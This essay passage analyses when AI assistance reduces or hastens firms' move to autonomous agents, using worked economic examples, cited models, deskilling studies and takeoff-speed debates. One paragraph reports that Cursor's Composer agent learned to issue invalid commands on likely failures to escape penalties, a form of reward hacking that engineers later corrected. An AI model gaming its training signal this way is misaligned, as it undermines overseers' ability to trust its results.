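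But an AI that can do 95 percent of a job is probably also more reliable than one that can do 80 percent. Suppose the weaker system makes a serious error in 10 percent of unchecked jobs and the better one in 1 percent, and a person would catch every error. With the weaker system, unchecked errors would cost $200 per job, more than the $100 the person costs, so the firm keeps her. With the better system, they would cost $20, less than the $25 she now costs. The firm therefore gains by removing her, even though doing so saves three quarters less in labor costs than before.

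It gains only $5 per job, or $1,000 a year, which might not pay for testing the new arrangement. If the amount of work is fixed, good assistance can therefore leave firms with little reason to rush into autonomy, even when it would be slightly cheaper.

### When cheaper work creates more work

Better assistance can make it more valuable to replace the person being assisted. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, she can finish 1,000 jobs when each takes her 2 hours, and 4,000 when a better assistant cuts that to 30 minutes. If AI could do the jobs without her, only computing power would limit the number. If each extra job is worth $150 and the firm can't find more qualified staff, an hour of her time is worth $75 with the weaker assistant and $300 with the better one, so an AI that could replace that hour becomes four times as valuable.

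If the firm can hire freely, the outcome depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Halving the price doubles the number of jobs customers want at an elasticity of 1 and quadruples it at an elasticity of 2. The next table assumes that computing costs $5 per job, competition keeps prices equal to costs, and customers want 200 jobs at $500 each. The gains include the value of extra jobs to customers, minus what they pay for them.

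| Elasticity of demand | Jobs a year with the better assistant | Jobs a year with no person | Gain from the better assistant | Remaining gain from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | $94,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 20,000 | $281,000 | $179,000 |
| 2 | 56,000 | 2,000,000 | $1.6 million | $8.3 million |

Assistance captures 95 percent of the total gain when demand is fixed, 61 percent at an elasticity of 1, and 16 percent at an elasticity of 2. Real demand wouldn't respond this strongly forever, but the decline in assistance's share as demand becomes more elastic doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

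At an elasticity of 2, employment also grows, with the firm going from one worker to four or five with the weaker assistant and about 14 with the better one. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) relates this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. An occupation grows in this way only if customers respond strongly to lower prices and technology is a poor substitute for its workers. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) finds a similar effect within a single job, where people spend more time on the tasks they are good at if those tasks can substitute for others.

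This growth is good for workers while it lasts, but it also increases the payroll that autonomy could eliminate, from about $450,000 with the weaker assistant to $1.4 million with the better one. Cheaper computing can add to the incentive to automate. If the cost of computing falls from $5 to 50 cents per job, the remaining gain more than doubles at an elasticity of 1 but stays at $5,000 when demand is fixed.

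### Which sectors resemble which case

The amount of work in payroll, tax returns and regulatory filings is probably close to fixed, because it depends on the number of employees and companies. Customer service after a sale is similar, since few people contact a company more often because its replies cost it less.

Health care looks more like the case where demand grows. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that households don't necessarily buy more cars or fridges as they get richer, but probably do want more health care. This is about income rather than price, but it suggests a large unmet demand. Research is another likely example, because one answer often raises further questions. Services that firms don't currently staff are also likely examples, such as the online retailer's answers to shoppers who hadn't bought anything yet.

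Software has features of both cases. Developers produced far more code when it became cheaper, but total use of new apps didn't rise. So demand for code may be elastic, while demand for finished apps is much less so. A company that wants hundreds of small internal tools would still be in the growing case.

These classifications are judgements about where the work comes from, not measured elasticities. A sector can also change category. The number of tax returns is fixed, for example, but people might ask for much more tax advice if it were cheap.

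### Errors that somebody else pays for

Autonomy often increases the losses from errors, but not always. In the X-ray experiment, seeing the AI's estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average, and Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. In such cases, removing the person can reduce errors as well as wage costs.

Firms may skip checking even where it helps. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contrasts the cost of automating work, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of checking it, which depends on human time.

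| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early AI products were mostly in the safe zone because a person can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work moves into the runaway risk zone, where results are harder to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will use AI there anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk.

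In our example, suppose unchecked work goes wrong in 2 percent of jobs, at a cost of $2,000 each time. The expected loss is $40 per job, so a $25 check is worthwhile. But if customers bear half of the loss, the firm saves $25 by skipping the check and loses only $20. It gains $5 per job, while its customers lose $20. The firm still weighs costs against benefits, but it leaves out the costs that fall on its customers.

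Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make firms pay for such harm. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, since both may have the same blind spots. Their model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much work is already in the runaway risk zone. The VentureBeat surveys suggest that some firms do hold back, perhaps because they have seen agents fail in front of customers.

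### When every firm automates too much

Competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their owners. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but all firms share the loss of sales when that worker has less to spend.

Take the job with $100 of human work left, and suppose AI could do the rest for $30, which saves s = $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income and would have spent half of the remainder on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses sales of

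ℓ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × $100 = $35.

These proportions match an example in the paper. With ten firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of the loss. It gains $66.50, while the industry gains $35 in total.

In the model, connecting AI to each further piece of work costs more than the last. The extra cost is k × α, where α is the share of work already automated. With N firms, each one on its own automates a share of

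(s − ℓ/N) / k,

although the share that would maximise their combined profits is only

(s − ℓ) / k.

If k is $100, each firm automates 66.5 percent of the work, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Firms that know this still automate 66.5 percent, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

If better assistance leaves only $25 of human work in the model and k stays the same, the two shares fall to about 17 and 9 percent. Assistance therefore weakens the pressure for autonomy, but firms still automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

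Competing firms automate too much only if there are more than ℓ/s of them and displaced workers don't recover all of their lost income. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and so would not automate too much. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, competing firms would automate too little. More productive AI increases the excess, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals.

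Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rivals, which is $31.50 in the example. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce excess automation but don't eliminate it, and a universal basic income leaves it unchanged. Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* objects that the basic income result follows from treating the income as a constant added to demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the result doesn't cover every design of basic income.

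A more serious weakness is the assumption that workers spend half their income on the products of one industry. If they spend 2 percent, the industry loses only $1.40 per automated task, and its firms have almost no collective reason to limit automation. Most of the lost spending then affects other industries. One half is more plausible for the economy as a whole, but the basic model leaves out what owners spend from their profits, and customers also benefit from lower prices.

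*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) includes more of these effects. Automation lowers household consumption in a scenario where few people own the gains, displaced workers struggle to retrain and old equipment loses its value. It raises consumption in a scenario where productivity grows faster and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two, so it is unclear whether automation is already excessive in this sense.

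### When keeping staff and replacing them can both be stable

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same link between wages and sales but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists at a fixed cost, or replace some or all of them with AI that it pays for by use. Teams provide better service, so firms that keep them earn more from each dollar of sales.

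Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, while an automated firm keeps 60. The team costs $100,000 a year, its members spend 60 percent of their pay on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere. If every firm keeps its team, each sells $530,000 of services a year. If every firm automates, each sells $470,000. The table shows one firm's annual profit.

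| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $324,000 | $276,000 |
| This firm automates | $318,000 | $282,000 |

A firm does best by doing whatever the others do, so it is stable for all firms to keep their teams or for all to automate. Each firm earns $42,000 more if they all keep their teams, but once they have all automated, none would gain by rebuilding its team alone. If firms reorganise at different times, they may automate because they expect others to do so and local demand to shrink.

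Both outcomes are stable only if the extra margin that a team earns exceeds its cost in the larger market but not in the smaller one. In this example, the team has to cost between about $94,000 and $107,000, a narrow range. All firms keep their teams if the cost is below that range and automate if it is above. More flexible wages and quick re-employment of displaced workers both narrow the range further.

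In this model, better assistance protects jobs if it increases what a team earns, but better autonomous AI puts them at risk. If automated firms could keep 62 cents of each dollar instead of 60, automation would become the only stable outcome. Each firm would then earn about $291,000, less than the $324,000 it earned with a team before the AI improved.

Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, much as some carmakers buy credits from makers of electric cars in California and China. The scheme needs no public money, and payments stop once every firm has a team again. The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, must continue as long as displaced workers lose income. But Banerjee and Wang find that letting automation continue can be better if few teams are left and rebuilding them is expensive.

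Neither model has been tested against data on AI adoption, but both show why a firm's calculation of its own interest can be a poor guide to what is good for its industry, even when the firm has all the facts. Rivalry between AI developers adds separate pressure for autonomy.

### Will full automation outcompete augmentation?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think that tools for people can't compete with autonomous systems in the long run. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare two ways to clean rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The founders expect AI to assist people at first, because its abilities are limited, and later to replace them in virtually every job.

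Barnett and colleagues also argue that society can't choose to stop at assistance. Different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that technologies arrive once the conditions are right. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is more like nuclear weapons, which many countries built because nothing else offered the same advantage, than nuclear power, which countries could restrict because they had other sources of energy.

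Mechanize's founders have a commercial interest in this view, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. The company builds simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for automating the economy, according to its launch statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* concedes that most programmers won't lose their jobs as soon as AI writes most code, since compilers already generate nearly all machine code and programmers are still employed.

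The room-cleaning example is a strong case for autonomy if there are a thousand dirty rooms and too few cleaners. If there are ten rooms and good tools have cut the cleaning time to a few minutes each, robots save little time and might break things a person would handle carefully. Like the ten-hour job, the example therefore depends on how much demand there is for the work.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have steered technology before. Solar power was once too expensive to compete, but subsidies and growing production made it cheap. Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, expects a similar learning curve for augmentation. It has more potential customers than automation, so its developers may get feedback faster. He thinks people should act now, because those who lose their income to automation can't pay for tools that would keep them competitive.

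The comparison with solar power has a weakness, because growing production can lower the cost of an assistant but not of the person's time. Even if the AI in our example became free, the last 30 minutes of human work would still cost $25, and cheaper AI would make the autonomous system cheaper too. To remain competitive, augmentation has to reduce human time almost to nothing or make the person's contribution worth paying for. Drago suggests that personal AI systems could make it worth paying for by drawing on people's tastes and local knowledge, but he accepts that augmentation may not stay competitive on every task.

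A different reply is that automation may remain incomplete for a long time. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) compares imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which isn't a first step towards jumping the whole way. The comparison fits work where a rare error is disastrous. It fits less well where failures do little harm and the firm can try again. Gradual improvement has also led to autonomy in at least one case, Tesla's progress from driver assistance to driverless taxis.

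### Which premises survive

Because firms can't capture the same gain twice, better assistance always reduces the remaining gain from any given autonomous system. In the example with an elasticity of 2, it reduces that gain only from $9.5 million to $8.3 million.

The weakest premise is that assistance leaves little to be gained from autonomy. This holds where the amount of work is roughly fixed or where people add something that customers will pay for, but it fails where cheaper work creates much more demand or where qualified staff are scarce.

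Autonomy adds costs from errors in many fields, but these costs fall as AI improves, and they may fall faster than the wages that autonomy could still save. Buyers weigh only their own costs and benefits. Liability rules can make them account for harm to customers, but not for the sales that their job cuts take from other firms.

Gains from assistance should weaken the pressure for autonomy most in work such as tax filing, where volume is stable and a firm has to pay for its own mistakes, and least in research and in services with long waiting lists.

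## How the use of assistants makes later autonomy cheaper

Using AI assistants can reduce the added benefit of autonomous agents but still hasten their arrival, because it may also make them easier to develop and adopt. It creates records that developers can train agents on, brings in revenue that pays for research, and leads firms to connect AI to their files and software. It also gets people used to relying on AI, and may weaken the skills that make workers worth keeping involved. The evidence is strongest for learning from use in software and for growing trust. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and the case for connections rests mostly on reasoning.

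### Learning from use

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which AI gets better at a task as data on that task accumulate. AI's productivity at the task is

f × D^η

where D is the amount of data, f measures how useful the data are, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra data lose their value. Every unit of work adds to D, whether a person or AI does it. Firms hand a task to AI once that costs less than paying people, so people who do the task are training their own replacement.

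People who use assistants may be training autonomous AI slowly. With η = 0.2, the value in the paper's numerical examples, doubling the data makes AI only 15 percent more productive. Doubling its productivity takes 32 times as much data.

How far automation goes depends on whether AI's learning is balanced across tasks. Suppose a tax firm gives advice in writing and by phone, and has more data on written advice. If customers need both, the firm has to keep providing both, so its AI gets data on each and can eventually take over all the advice. If customers readily accept one in place of the other, the firm expands written advice, AI learns even more about it, and human advisers continue to handle the phone calls.

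In the model, learning is balanced if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is at most 1/η, which is 5 in the example. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1, and under that assumption AI would eventually do nearly everything. The same happens at any elasticity if data on each task also help AI with related tasks, and through them with all the others.

The last few tasks take very long to automate. With η = 0.2, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls with the fourth root of time, so it halves each time the number of years elapsed grows 16-fold. If people still did 4 percent of tasks after 10 years, they would do 2 percent after 160 years. But this assumes a fixed stock of capital, including computing power. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive.

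The model does not include assistants, and it assumes that all work leaves usable data. In practice, a finished spreadsheet rarely contains a record of how someone made it. An assistant built into the software can keep that record, including the suggestions the person rejected. Assistance could therefore speed up automation more than ordinary work would.

### What developers have learned from users

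Cursor trains its autocomplete on the suggestions that programmers accept and reject, and the tool handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified scoring rule. The model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it makes none. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns

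0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only if p is above 25 percent. Training therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the programmer is likely enough to want it.

The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. The retraining data made the assistant less distracting but hardly increased how much work it did.

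Cursor later used the same approach for its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version, retrained on users' responses, every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, about 2 percent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and users sent about 3 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

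This is a documented case of developers applying an assistant's training method to an agent. But the benefit to autonomy is limited, because the gains are small, the data come from people who already use the agent, and developers still train coding agents mainly in simulated environments.

Training on users' responses can also reinforce bad behaviour. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Cursor's engineers corrected both problems. They expect agents to get feedback less often as tasks become longer, but they expect each response to cover a complete result.

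Copilot's history suggests that records of work in progress are more useful for training than finished work. GitHub first trained the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions on pull requests, and it performed worse than a general model without that training. Pull requests leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and the moments when a programmer should change nothing. GitHub then recorded volunteers on its staff as they edited code, and a model trained on these sessions beat the general one. A small set of good recordings also worked better than a larger, less carefully chosen set.

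GitHub needed recordings of people at work, but it didn't need them from millions of customers. It later had a large AI model grade the suggestions, which let it train on code for which nobody had recorded the right edit.

### Recordings of office work

Meta tried to collect similar data from office work. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, describes software that Meta began installing on its American employees' computers in April 2026. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and occasionally took screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train agents that could do office tasks autonomously.

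These recordings covered ordinary computer work, whether or not it involved an assistant, so a company can collect such data without first selling assistants. It is also unclear whether Meta's recordings improved anything. *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (Token Runner, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether they were used to train any model.

AI companies also pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data. Farboodi and colleagues expect this paid work to matter mainly at the start, until AI can do a task well enough for its use to generate the data. That is plausible, but developers of coding agents still rely heavily on simulations even though the agents are already widely used. For office work, the claim that the use of assistants is training future agents is still mostly a forecast.

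### Money from assistants

Revenue from assistants has paid for only part of the development of agents. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Even if all the revenue came from assistants, it covered only 38 percent of the costs. Some of those costs were for serving existing customers, so not all of the revenue was available for developing new systems.

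The rest had to come from investors or borrowing. Investors may have been willing to pay because chatbots had shown that people wanted AI, in which case assistants contributed more than just their revenue. But investors could have funded agents directly, as Alphabet funded Waymo's driverless cars.

Agents now bring in substantial revenue themselves. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and growing. Revenue from assistants may have been important in funding the first agents, but developers depend on it less each year.

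### Connections and permissions

An assistant that answers questions about a firm's customers needs access to the customer database, and one that drafts replies needs access to email. Somebody has to build these links, check their security and decide which employees may use them. An agent can then use the same links.

Suppose building the links costs $200,000, an agent needs another $30,000 of work on extra permissions, and the agent would save $60,000 a year more than an assistant does. A firm starting from nothing would need almost four years to recover the cost of the agent, but one that has already paid for the links to use an assistant would need only six months.

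The code editor Cursor is an example of how quickly people can switch to an agent once the connections exist. When the company made its agent the default, customers already had the editor installed and their code open in it. They moved from suggestions to an agent that edits code without needing a new supplier or a new link to their files. But the agent was also more capable than Cursor's autocomplete, so we can't tell how much the existing connections contributed to the switch.

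The example with the $200,000 link may also assign the costs to the wrong step. Reading email is less risky than sending it, and reading an invoice is much less risky than paying it. If most of the expense comes from making it safe for AI to act, a read-only assistant saves the firm little on a later agent. Firms can also keep permission to read separate from permission to act, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. Connections plausibly make autonomy cheaper, but there is no good estimate of how much.

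Connections to a firm's systems can also favour its existing supplier. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in its customers' systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model wouldn't easily displace it. Such a customer may find it easier to give its existing agent more freedom than to start again with another company's assistant.

### Growing trust

People who check an AI's work also learn how often it is wrong. If they find no errors in 250 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent, provided they would notice any error and future cases are similar. Utah's rule that doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals works this way.

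Checking 250 cases isn't enough when mistakes are dangerous. Showing that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 checked cases with no such error. A trial of that size would be expensive, but an assistant in wide use can produce the same record as a by-product of normal work. A firm still has to keep the record, and it applies only to the version of the AI and the kind of work that people checked.

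The best evidence of growing trust comes from Claude Code, where full automatic approval is about twice as common among experienced users as among new ones. Anthropic cautions that part of this difference may come from people changing the default setting to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before becoming experienced. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many of them are probably still supervising it.

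Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between how much freedom AI could handle and how much people give it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that AI can do more than people ask of it. All three companies sell AI, so they have an interest in persuading customers to delegate more.

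The Claude Code data cover people who already use an agent. They suggest that supervising an agent leads people to supervise it less, but they don't show that people who trust an assistant are quicker to adopt an agent. Trust can also fall, as it may have among the firms in the VentureBeat surveys.

### Loss of skill

Assistance could also make autonomy more attractive by making people worse at the work. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 25 of them but wrongly changes 10 right answers, so she prevents 15 mistakes overall. If she loses a fifth of her ability to spot errors, she corrects only 20 and prevents 10 overall, a third fewer. The firm then loses less by removing her, even though the AI has not improved.

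The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

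*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Examinations in which the doctor found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4 percent | – | 22.4 percent |
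| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

The Polish study counts adenomas, the growths most likely to lead to cancer, while the Norwegian study counts any growth at least 5 millimetres across.

The share of examinations in which the Polish doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study wasn't randomised, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the drop.

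In Norway, AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group's final figure was higher, but the gain nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, so it doesn't show that they learned from the AI.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a substantial loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Since AI didn't improve those doctors' results, they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

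In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in programming by asking 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave some students an agent that edited the code and others a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

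Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. They were slightly better at adding features because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent were worse at adding features.

The way students reviewed the agent's work also seemed to affect how much they understood. Those who moved on to the next instruction without approving the changes answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 78 percent for those who approved each file separately. But these groups contained only six and seven students, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even the careful reviewers understood less than the average student with the chatbot.

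This experiment suggests that supervised agents, rather than assistants, are the main threat to understanding, because students who had to write the code themselves still knew how it worked. But the experiment lasted about two hours, so it shows that people can fail to learn how a particular program works, not that they lose the ability to program.

In other cases, assistance builds skill. The support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues stayed more productive when their assistant was down. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

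Loss of skill is also an odd reason to expect more autonomy, because it makes AI failures more dangerous. A hospital that notices its doctors getting worse at examinations might ask them to do some without AI, or to use AI less.

### How assistance can hold autonomy back

Workers who benefit from assistants have a reason to resist autonomous AI. In Ide and Talamàs's model, co-pilots give workers as a group the highest possible income, but the most knowledgeable workers earn more with autonomous AI. Those workers often have the most influence over how a firm uses it, so workers may not resist together.

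*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording of their work, and that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption. Later in June, Meta paused the programme because sensitive data had been exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). In September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended.

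Workers can evidently make training data harder to collect, but the leak may have mattered more than the petition. The protest was also about surveillance, so it isn't clear evidence that people who gain from assistants will defend their jobs against agents. Some people who use assistants would prefer agents. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had worked with the chatbot rated their wish to use an agent next time at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

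Rules that require a responsible person also slow autonomy, and assistance can make it easier to keep those rules in place. In Sweden's breast screening trial, AI assistance cut the number of readings by 44 percent while a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Without that help, a country with too few radiologists might have to choose between long waiting lists and letting AI read some images alone. A rule requiring human review can still lead to autonomy if it ends after enough successful reviews, as Utah's does.

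Better tools for spotting errors give a firm less reason to drop intermediate human checks. In the three-step job from Demirer and colleagues' model, if the AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking only at the end saves about 20 minutes of human time over checking every step. If better tools cut the time a person spends on each attempt from ten minutes to two, the saving falls to about 4 minutes.

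The same tools could eventually check the work without a person. GitHub already uses an AI grader to judge edit suggestions during training, and a firm could use a similar grader to approve an agent's work. That would be unsafe if, as Catalini and colleagues warn, the grader and the agent have the same blind spots. A firm could test this while people still review the work, by counting the errors that the reviewers find and the grader misses.

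## What this implies for the speed of AI takeoff

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for two events. One is a takeoff in capability, when AI goes from useful at some work to far better than people at nearly all of it. The other is an economic takeoff, when world output starts to grow many times faster than it does now. Either can be gradual while the other is sudden.

Suppose AI produces 1 percent of the world's output and its output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent a year. Total output grows by less than 6 percent in the third year but by 38 percent in the seventh. Someone watching only total output would see a sudden change, although AI's output grew at the same rate throughout. Conversely, a sudden advance inside one company might take years to affect the economy.

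If assistive AI delivers most of the benefit, the step to full autonomy adds little. That step could be abrupt if assistive AI delivers only a small part of the benefit, or if people don't use it before autonomous agents arrive.

### How big is the last step?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that somebody will build slightly weaker AI before anyone builds the most powerful kind, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. In his view, the weaker AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast as the strongest AI could produce. His test of this view is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in recent decades.

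Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, replied that growth could stay around 5 percent a year until an AI system suddenly kills everyone. In his view, weaker AI might be very capable, but regulation limits how much more housing or medical care it can produce, and firms are slow to adopt it. Steady growth would therefore be no evidence that dangerous AI is far away. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, notes that Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

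Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that firms have to do a lot of tedious work to fit an assistant into their processes, whereas a good enough agent could join a company like a new remote employee, with its own accounts and instructions. He expected many firms to still be integrating assistants when such agents arrived, so much of the gain from both would come at once.

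| | What weaker AI could achieve | What people get from it in time | Growth before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nearly as much as the strongest AI | Most of it | Very high |
| Yudkowsky | Much less than the strongest AI | Little, because of regulation and slow adoption | Close to normal |
| Aschenbrenner | A good deal | Part of it, because integration is slow | Moderate, followed by a jump |

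Aschenbrenner was right that firms leave much of the gain from assistants unused, as Taobao did. But agents haven't fitted into firms the way new employees do. Taobao's first agent could handle only a small share of chats, and many firms still won't let agents change live systems without approval. Agents need permissions, tests and somebody to answer for their mistakes, which slows the move from assistants to agents. Some of these obstacles may disappear if agents become good enough to do the integration work themselves.

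### Why the last tasks matter most

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how growth can stay moderate even if AI takes over most work. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks left to people limit growth.

A simple version gives an exact limit. Let β be the share of tasks that AI does, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. Even if AI's output on its own tasks is free and unlimited, total output can rise by a factor of at most

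1 / (1 − β)^(1/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0, this limit is Amdahl's law. The limit loosens as σ rises, because the economy can make do with relatively less of what people produce.

| Share of tasks done by AI (β) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 100 percent | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The gains from partial automation are therefore limited but not necessarily small, and they depend on how quickly people's share of the tasks shrinks. With σ = 0.5, the limit on output rises by about 4 percent a year if that share falls by 2 percent a year, and by about 23 percent a year if it falls by 10 percent a year.

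Once machines do every task, including making more machines, output no longer depends on the number of people. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests 30 percent of output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.3 × 50% − 5% = 10% a year. Better technology raises output per dollar of machines, which speeds up growth, and if machines also do the research, they improve that technology themselves.

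*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that growth models often predict explosive growth by default if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The prediction holds without increasing returns to scale and despite delays to investment. Automating most tasks is enough only if the remaining tasks don't limit output, which economists who stress weak links dispute. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to data on past automation and found that growth would speed up very slowly. Output would be only 4 percent higher in 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

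That forecast assumes AI spreads through the economy roughly as earlier machines did. Jones (2026) also treats weak links as a source of delay, not a permanent limit. Neither result rules out a sudden takeoff if AI quickly takes over the remaining tasks. An economy that kept a person involved in every piece of work would stay in one of the upper rows of the table, however good its AI became.

### From partial to full automation

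Tom Davidson, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 how long the move from partial to full automation would take. He measured from the point when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could do all of it. His main estimate was about three years.

This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Davidson expected AI to be able to do all cognitive work in the early 2040s and a fifth of it only a few years earlier, but AI in late 2026 may well be able to do a fifth already.

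Davidson's method is still useful because it shows how partial automation can shorten the time to full automation. His central guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as 20 percent automation. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If it grows tenfold every year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. But AI that does part of the research makes it grow faster. If the first tenfold increase takes a year and each one after that takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the total is 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about two and a half years.

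A smaller gap would leave even less time for assistive tools to spread through the economy. Davidson also pointed out that the economic effects could arrive faster than the new abilities if firms adopt advanced AI more quickly than weaker AI.

### How much faster AI research has become

AI research matters most for takeoff speed, because faster research brings forward AI that can do everything else. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, agents that automate this research would compress many years of progress into months.

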